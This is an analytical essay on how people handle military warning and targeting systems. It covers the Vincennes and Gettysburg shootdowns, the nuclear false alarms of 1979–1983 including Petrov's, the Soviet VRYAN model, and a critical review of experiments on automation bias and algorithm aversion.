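Two more people could have caught his error before the ship fired. The officer beside Rogers who advised him on air threats had a console that displayed the same altitude, but he passed on the report of a descent without checking it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers didn't check the altitude either. He did not normally read his console, because he thought his operators were better at it.

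For the Gulf deployment, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and also put him in charge of radio communication with the regional commander. This weakened the check on Rogers's own judgment, because an inexperienced officer took over the post that would normally have given him a second opinion. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, thought this a sound tactical decision whose effects Rogers could not have foreseen. He criticised the adviser much more strongly, who could have seen the aircraft's true height at a glance.

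### What the captain of the Sides thought

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, ordered a radio warning and then had his fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft. A fighter pilot would probably have had a receiver that detects such radar and reacted, but airliners normally don't carry one, and this aircraft kept climbing. It also gave off none of an F-14's radar signals. According to Cox, Carlson judged it to be a civilian airliner.

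The 1988 findings differ slightly. They record that Carlson judged the aircraft a "non-threat", partly because of how far from the Sides it would pass and how little an F-14 could do to a ship. Those reasons would matter only if he thought it might still be an F-14. Two of his crew had recognised a regular airline flight and said they reported it to an officer, who did not recall hearing this. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, Carlson did not learn until minutes after the crash that his own specialists had correctly read the airliner's transponder. He probably judged the aircraft harmless without being certain what it was.

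Carlson did not pass his assessment on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had a better picture than he did. In a sense it did, but he overestimated what the crew were getting out of their system. His trust in the system removed one of the last chances to correct them.

Carlson later became a public critic of Rogers. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes him as saying that restraint was not the ship's "long suit", and he reported that other officers called it "Robo Cruiser". His public criticism of Rogers is a reason to treat his account with some care, though the 1988 findings support most of it.

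### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, though some recent writers on military AI say that it did and that the crew overrode it. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Fogarty report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. The ship's automatic rule for labelling unknown tracks as enemies applied only to those flying faster than 1,150 knots.

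Aegis displayed the aircraft's altitude, speed, course and Mode III code. All of these were consistent with an airliner, and the steady climb strongly suggested one. But Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along civilian air routes, so the data were not enough to identify the aircraft. People assigned both the "assumed enemy" and "F-14" labels.

The opposite explanation, that the ship's computers classified the aircraft as probably hostile and the captain simply accepted the classification, is also wrong. The physicist Zimmerman (1988) proposed it about two weeks after the shootdown, when it was a reasonable guess, but Fogarty's findings contradicted it a month later.

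### Stress, bad displays or distrust of the machine?

The crew's expectations explain why their errors all suggested an attack better than stress alone, the explanation officials favoured, though the crew was certainly under a lot of stress. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. A crew with that experience would naturally expect the next aircraft they challenged to be military too. But ten civilian flights were scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July, while F-14s had flown only one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. The gun battle under way certainly made a fighter more likely than usual, but an airliner was still a real possibility.

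The flaws in the displays closely match the crew's errors. The large screens could not show height. The consoles showed it only as a number, so an operator had to remember the last reading to know whether an aircraft was climbing. The query device kept querying the airfield after the track had moved, and the track number changed without an alert. The controls were also awkward, at least for a novice. In the last three minutes, one operator pressed the guidance-radar request button more than 20 times because the inexperienced air-defence coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" and getting a message to select a weapon.

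Still, the displays were readable. The officer who called out a possible airliner saw that the plane was climbing, as did several people on the USS Sides, a less sophisticated ship.

Algorithm aversion is the weakest of the three explanations. Aegis did not advise the crew on what the aircraft was, so they had no advice to reject. There is also no record of a crew member seeing the altitude rise and deciding that the computer was wrong. The adviser's remark about data comes closest, but the problem was more that he didn't look at his screen than that he distrusted it. The crew also believed one electronic reading, the Mode II code, far too readily.

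Poor equipment design probably best explains the initial F-14 label, and the crew kept it most likely because of expectation under stress. Kahn and colleagues attribute to the Navy a habit of trusting its people over its systems. That habit made matters worse, because the adviser and the captain relied on colleagues when they could have read the number themselves.

It is much less certain whether a correct picture would have saved the airliner, and the investigators' superiors disagreed about it. Crowe thought the mistakes were not decisive, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was closing on a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings, and even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance. Crist thought the final report of a descent may have been "pivotal". Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis system.

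Crowe's argument is too generous. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles but then waited, because the ship had picked up no radar signals from an F-14. He was evidently still weighing the evidence, and Fogarty's team considered height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. If Rogers had heard "climbing through 12,000 feet", he might well have waited longer, though he had only about a minute left.

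### What the Navy changed

Nobody was disciplined, as Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the one letter of censure, and Rogers later received a medal for his tour. Carlucci promised changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for their operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a query device that follows the selected track. He also recommended missile drills in which some targets fly like airliners, a kind of practice that Patriot crews still lacked in 2003.

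The shootdown also led the Navy to run a research programme through the 1990s called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its psychologists found that experienced officers usually recognise a familiar kind of situation, or build a story that explains the data, and act on that. They seldom compare options. The researchers therefore designed a display that showed the evidence for and against each explanation of a track, along with its recent history, so that officers could see when an aircraft was climbing.

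In simulated crises, experienced command teams with the new display picked out more of the important contacts early and spent less time asking each other to clarify the situation. They also took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results are encouraging, but a display can help officers respond to real attackers without making them less likely to fire at an airliner like Flight 655, so that risk needs a separate test.

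### The Gettysburg, 36 years later

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two of the US Navy's own F/A-18s as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other, but no one was killed or seriously injured, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The ships had just shot down two cruise missiles and two drones launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the downed jet's crew at first assumed the Gettysburg's missile was aimed at another Houthi missile or drone. Aboard the cruiser, their aircraft was labeled as a Houthi anti-ship missile.

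Like the Vincennes crew, the Gettysburg crew was under attack, expected another attacker and fired at an aircraft that wasn't one. But Aegis had worked exceptionally well on the Vincennes, whereas the Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg found a long pattern of failed equipment and rushed training, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

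*New details emerge after Navy investigations into carrier strike group's mishaps* (Shepherd, 2025) adds that the incident exposed dysfunction and miscommunication among the strike group's leaders. *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that Navy officials called it preventable despite the pressure of combat. The Pentagon was much more forgiving in 1988, when Crowe insisted that Rogers had done what his nation expected of him.

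## What did people do when warning computers reported a nuclear attack?

In the publicly known cases where computers falsely reported a nuclear attack, nobody launched a weapon in response. But the officers involved had advantages that the Patriot and Vincennes air-defence crews lacked when they fired at aircraft that posed no threat. This weakens the common claim that these cases prove human judgement makes such systems safe.

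In the United States, satellites watched for the heat of missile engines and radars tracked missiles in flight. Computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, combined these readings and sent the results to the Pentagon's command post, its backup, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. According to the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four posts. Officers could therefore check NORAD's results against some of the original data.

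The people who monitored the warning systems had frequent practice at evaluating alarms. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 3,703 routine conference calls about sensor signals and changes, and 147 more about detections that might threaten North America. Only four alarms went to the next level, which brought in senior commanders. None reached the final level, which would have included the president.

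### November 1979: a realistic attack

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the software got into the live warning system. Nobody could later reproduce the exact fault, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive. Another National Security Archive page says the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

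Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the simulated attack had the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles, so its pattern gave officers no reason to doubt it. They had reason to doubt it because of the direct feeds from radars and satellites, which Defense Secretary Harold Brown described to President Carter in a memo that accompanies Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that these feeds contradicted NORAD's display. The display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches.

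Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says eight minutes. Either could be too long in a real attack, since warning of a missile from a nearby submarine might come only three to seven minutes before it landed. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Nuclear forces stayed at their normal level of alert.

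### June 1980: a faulty chip

Seven months later a 46-cent chip failed at NORAD. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly turned some zeros into 2s. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending, so they could not see the error.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) pieces together the events of 3 June from documents that sometimes conflict. Times are Eastern.

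| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:29 | With SAC's screen clear, the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
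| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a conference; soon afterwards a screen shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer brings in senior commanders |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers disbelieved the screens within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers on the screens differed between posts and did not develop as they would in an attack. The alarm still took 33 minutes to end, slightly longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have needed to arrive.

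The senators concluded that people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. Podvig, however, argues that a human in the loop guarantees very little, despite official assurances that humans will control nuclear weapons. In his view, the officers had enough information to end the alarm before the first conference but kept following their procedures.

SAC's behaviour supports him. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack, which left little room for judgement. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the screens showed false missiles again. Although everyone had good reason to distrust the screens, SAC sent its crews back to their aircraft and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

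Hart and Goldwater defended these alerts as prudent, because bombers would have had only minutes to escape and could not attack without further orders. That is a good argument for a precaution that is easy to take and reverse, but it depends on the other side not misreading the precaution. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive, when reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert, a US official could only hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

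GAO, Congress's auditor, took the risk more seriously than the senators did. It reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 it testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", though neither phrase means that a nuclear launch was close.

In one story, a senior official believed an alarm. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, heard in a 3 a.m. call that 250 missiles were incoming, and in a second call that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. A minute before he planned to call Carter, he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates placed this in November 1979, but Podvig links it to 3 June 1980, which better fits a 3 a.m. call.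 The story is second-hand, but if it is true, the man closest to the president was more easily convinced than the duty officers, who could see the sensor data.

Most of the repairs made it easier to compare sources. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and changed their format. SAC told its duty officer to check the direct feeds in most circumstances before alerting crews. Brzezinski (1980) reported in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* a permanent secure telephone link between the posts, meant to help officers override false computer warnings faster.

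### Petrov's five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less information. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. An alarm sounded, and the computers reported one American launch, then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors.

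The satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders about 30 minutes' warning, compared with 15 from ground radars, so Petrov had no radar data for about the first 15 minutes. The radars later showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, but he had apparently made up his mind before they could have detected a missile.

Petrov expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) reports that he also did not fully trust the new system. He knew the system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its algorithms, and says it had entered service before it was fully ready. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked this kind of knowledge about how their system could fail.

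He told his superiors the alarm was false. Investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for the system's flaws.

At least three higher command centres stood between Petrov's bunker and any decision to launch, and Soviet planners had built their forces mainly to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. His main reason for doubting the warning would also be risky to use as a general rule, because an officer who applied it in November 1979, when screens showed a massive attack, would have concluded that the war had started.

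### Why holding back was right

Surprise attacks are so unlikely in peacetime that almost every alarm is false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that warning computers never miss a real attack but raise a false alarm on one day in 100. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If a severe crisis raises that chance to one in 100, about half the alarms are real.

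If a second sensor that would miss only one real attack in 100 shows nothing, the chance that the crisis alarm is real drops from a half to about 1%. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had a second source, and the prior chance of an attack was low. Petrov had neither advantage to the same degree, because relations were very tense and the radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. His case is therefore the best evidence for individual judgement.

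Expectations also shaped what the Vincennes crew believed, but they expected an attack. Nuclear officers in a crisis might expect one too. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended much worse if they had come during serious tension or Soviet missile tests.

Sensors can also be wrong. On 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. It had detected part of a rocket falling out of orbit. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started an emergency call with the defense secretary, the top general and Brzezinski. Officers considered the call but did not start it at once. Checking the computer's output against the radar would not have exposed this error, because it came from the radar.

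The record of safe outcomes is also a small and biased sample. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, counted seven American false alarms since 1960. The four from October 1979 to June 1980, and Petrov's, bring the total to twelve. If each had carried a 22% chance of a launch, all twelve would still have passed without one about one time in twenty. The sample is biased because, if any alarm had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the record.

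The real risk was almost certainly far below 22%, because the command systems were designed to require many further steps before a launch. The twelve good outcomes alone are not enough to show that the risk was that low.

### VRYAN: a score instead of an alarm

An officer who doubts an alarm finds out within half an hour whether it was real. Soviet leaders also received computer output that nobody could check by waiting. In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began running a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

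Most of what is publicly known about VRYAN comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The model reportedly combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic strength. Its designers chose these data because they thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the model up to date.

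The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. Soviet experts considered their country safe from an American first strike at a score of 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the score was 45, and they regarded 40 as critical. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The review also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors blacked out who made it.

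KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The model measured relative strength, so it could not test that assumption. If American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, a score of 60 would fall to 45, even if nobody in Washington had considered an attack. A reader who shared the analysts' assumption would see a growing threat in each monthly report of a lower score.

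Intelligence from KGB officers abroad was a poor check on the model. In Operation RYAN, the KGB had ordered these officers to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. According to a CIA monograph (1997), memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the operation. Reports from officers under orders to find signs of an attack could easily reinforce the fear that had prompted the orders.

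VRYAN's influence is uncertain. The Politburo, the ruling committee, reportedly received its results every month, and the board suspected that the model appealed to leaders who had almost all trained as engineers. But the board called the effect on the Politburo's thinking "not clear", and found no link to military plans and no evidence of contingency plans based on the scores. The board's chronology also dates "reason restored" to autumn 1984, the year the score stood at 45. The model may have strengthened the leaders' fears, but they had other reasons to be afraid, including new American missiles in Europe.

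### How close was the war scare to war?

The most disputed moment is Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* describes American photographs of fully armed fighters on air-defence alert at an East German base.

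The board concluded that Soviet leaders genuinely feared a first strike, and that American actions in 1983 might have unintentionally put relations between the two countries on a "hair trigger". American intelligence had judged the opposite at the time. In a December 1983 analysis, published by the National Security Archive, the CIA said that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and that it expected no military confrontation soon. American intelligence also dismissed Soviet warnings as propaganda in two national estimates in 1984.

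Historians still disagree about whether the scare was real. The National Security Archive (2015) says the board's report shows that it was, but acknowledges "vehement disagreements" and quotes a description of the debate as "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis".

The evidence that Soviet leaders were really afraid is fairly strong, because much of it was secret. Propaganda does not explain private orders to KGB officers, or why the navy cut the time its submarines needed to launch from four hours to 20 minutes. The CIA's 1997 monograph says the Kremlin also exploited the scare at home, but its leaders could still have believed in it.

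The evidence that war was close is much weaker. Most of the measures the board lists would also make sense for a country that expected to be attacked. That fear was still dangerous because Soviet doctrine favoured striking first once a NATO nuclear attack seemed imminent.

The American officers in charge of Able Archer saw signs of the unusual Soviet alert but did not raise their own in response. The board credits them with reducing the danger, but says they acted "correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might really be afraid.

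## Do people accept a machine's wrong answers or reject its right ones?

People do both, and how readily they follow advice depends a lot on how sure they were of their own answer beforehand. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give some people right advice and others wrong advice, then count who changes their mind. Accidents don't allow this comparison, since nobody can rerun the Vincennes shootdown with a different label on the screen. However, nobody in the experiments is in danger, and many participants have never served in an armed force.

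### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures, with feedback and no time limit. In each of ten further rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft.

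After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could keep their answer or switch. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description.

Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure understates their willingness to follow the advice, because random advice agrees with a person about half the time, leaving no reason to switch. If nearly all the switches followed a disagreement, participants switched in almost half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

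People with some background in AI relied on the algorithm more than those with the least or the most. Background was scored by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores switched answers in 20% of rounds after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with higher scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge expect too much of it, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails.

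This is plausible, but the curve does not measure automation bias directly, because it includes switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. The fall at the top also rests on few people, since only 25 participants in the whole sample answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The participants who did badly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. When they changed their answers on an algorithm's advice, those with little background in AI ended up right only about half the time, no better than chance, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most background.

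Most participants weren't good at the task. They averaged 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so much of the switching was probably reasonable. People who had done well in practice relied on the algorithm less. Those with five right answers switched in 18% of rounds after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those with none.

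### Cadets against civilians

To see whether soldiers would do better, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 earlier participants aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

The paper gives two pairs of figures for automation bias, which differ by a factor of two because they use different denominators. All the figures below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

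| What the researchers counted | Out of which rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong (516 for cadets, 1,592 for civilians) | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | The same rounds | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, adjusted by a statistical model | Only easier rounds with wrong AI advice (870, both groups together) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

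People could follow wrong advice only in the rounds where the AI was wrong, which were about half of the total. Counting only those rounds roughly doubles the error rates, to about 7.8% (20 errors in half of 516 rounds) and 18.0% (143 in half of 1,592). The statistical model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and attitudes to it, but this seems to change little.

For most purposes the better figures are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, because they measure how often wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. They still understate the risk for someone who starts out right, because they include rounds in which the participant was already wrong and the AI agreed. The cadets' rate rests on very few errors, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (4.4% to 12.1%), but it doesn't overlap with the civilians' interval (15.0% to 21.3%).

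The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call this rejection algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets and civilians showed it equally, and that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the 229 rejections counted for cadets make up about 89% of their rounds in which the AI was right. Cadets had classified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so they can hardly have disagreed with right advice that often. In most of those rounds, their first answer was presumably right and already matched the AI's.

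The researchers say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice. That would give about 524 rounds for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians before any filtering, almost exactly the numbers in the paper. If the rounds weren't filtered, the 44.4% and 45.1% are very weak evidence about aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

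The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians is better supported, but the reason for it is uncertain. The researchers suggest that West Point's training in AI and high-stakes decisions helped, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, however, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The civilians also scored only 52% in practice, close to guessing, so the cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft or have tried harder. The model adjusts for practice scores, but these were based on five pictures, which is a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, and the civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots were common.

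Cadets responded more sensibly than civilians to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told testing was unfinished, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The exact levels are doubtful because the paper gives the cadets' overall switching rate as 6.5% in one place and 14% in another, but the contrast between the groups is clear.

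This is some evidence of calibrated trust, but the cadets relied on a description, and the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Relying on descriptions would help an army that described its software honestly, but harm one that oversold it, as the US Army did with Patriot's.

### Giving way to a robot, ignoring a label

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference in a simulated drone mission, run with 135 people in a laboratory and repeated with 423 online. In each round, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants chose again, then decided whether to fire a missile.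 The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Almost nobody changed their answer when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, people were somewhat less willing to give way if they had first identified civilians rather than enemies. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill.

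The researchers call this overtrust and suggest that people could have worked out that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed half the time and had said it was fallible. That expects too much of the participants. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time and assumes the robot is right 75% of the time. When they disagree, the robot is more likely to be right, by about 56% to 44%, so switching makes sense. The participant would also expect about five disagreements in twelve rounds. The random robot disagreed about six times, and nobody could tell the difference without feedback, which the researchers never gave.

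The problem was that participants assumed the robot was good at the task. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, though they had no evidence that it was skilled or better than they were. The people most impressed by the robot's intelligence also deferred to it most often.

Trainee officers in Australia did almost the opposite. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 of them in the role of a gunner covering a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, while others had labels that imitated object-recognition software and could be right or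 wrong.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants decided correctly. This goes against both the hope that such software will prevent mistakes and the fear that soldiers will obey it blindly. Dobos and colleagues think participants trusted their own eyes, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong.

Participants seem to have judged poorly by eye. In one series of clips, they did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, which is standard for this kind of data, they imply about 93% correct decisions with the rifle and only 29% with the camera in the sharper footage, meaning that participants usually shot the person with the camera. Accurate labels could have helped a lot in the camera clips, but the researchers don't report the labels' effect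 on those clips separately.

The study is also too small to show that labels have no effect, though participants seem to have given them little weight. In its most precise model, the results are compatible with accurate labels reducing the odds of a correct decision by a third or raising them by half, relative to the average clip.

### Is it the machine, or any advice?

Holbrook's study had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people defer to machines more than to other people. A more humanlike robot had little more influence than a plain one. In the online experiment, people reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked and in 65.1% of those with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

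Experiments that include a human adviser have found little difference between how people respond to human and algorithmic advice. The West Point cadets switched about as often on an analyst's advice (6.1%) as on an algorithm's (6.5%). In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, people followed a well-tested analyst slightly more than a well-tested algorithm, but preferred the algorithm when neither had been fully tested.

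In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), working with a researcher from Britain's defence laboratory, asked 295 people online whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. A card beside each face gave a prediction from an AI or from humans, and half of the predictions were wrong. On average, participants' answers matched 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones, with no significant difference between the two sources.

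Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it when it was right and disregarding it when it was wrong. Their numbers don't really support this. In an earlier study, people classified such faces with 67% accuracy without guidance. At that rate, they would have matched about 27 of 40 right predictions and 13 of 40 wrong ones without seeing any of them. With the guidance, people agreed with about four more predictions in 40, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and their overall accuracy was almost unchanged at 66%. They did check the guidance, since they accepted far more right predictions than wrong ones, but this check was no more discriminating than their unaided judgement.

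Familiarity with an adviser may not much change how people respond to its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

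That choice has no right answer, so it can't reveal automation bias, and a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," yet the robot swayed about as large a share of cadets as the human did. The influence was also short-lived, since 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again when the assistant then gave the opposite advice.

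If people follow software about as much as they follow a colleague, replacing an analyst with an algorithm won't necessarily make an officer more gullible. But a faulty algorithm can do more damage than a faulty analyst, because it can give the same wrong advice to every unit that uses it. This happened in 2003, when linked Patriot batteries confirmed each other's false missile track.

### What could reconcile the results

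The studies differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say why their results vary. The switching rates below for the two aircraft studies are upper limits that assume people switched only after a disagreement.

| Study | Accuracy without advice | Own answer first? | What people heard about the adviser | How far they followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 53% (practice) | Yes | Well tested, or still being tested | Up to 46% of disagreements |
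| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 77% (practice) | Yes | The same | Up to 28% of disagreements |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 65–72% | Yes | It could be wrong | 58–67% of disagreements |
| Pearson and colleagues | 67% (earlier study) | No | Nothing about its accuracy | About 4 extra matches in 40 |
| Dobos and colleagues | Varied greatly by clip | No | It could be wrong | No detectable effect |

Difficulty explains part of this. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched their answers about three percentage points more often with each step up in difficulty. Harder rounds both allowed less time and hid the aircraft better, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. But Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine more often than Horowitz and Kahn's, even though they were more accurate on their own.

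Confidence fits these results better than accuracy does. Holbrook's participants rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, with an average of about 50 among those who gave way and 66 among those who held firm. All of them were relying on their memory of a symbol that had vanished, so they could not check their answers. The Australian trainees could still see the stranger on the screen and apparently felt sure of what they saw, even when they were wrong. This suggests that people use advice to fill gaps in what they think they know. They would then rely on it too much when they are unsure and the machine is bad, and too little when they are sure but mistaken.

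Having people commit to an answer before they see the advice is a popular remedy, and it has some support. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which prompts to think more analytically reduced overreliance, and they propose a period of deliberation before the AI's advice appears. But their participants did commit first, and most still reversed themselves when the robot's answer differed. None of these studies compared the same task with and without committing first, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Committing first would also be hard to arrange at many military consoles, because operators may see the advice immediately. A Patriot operator, for example, usually sees the software's label as soon as the track appears.

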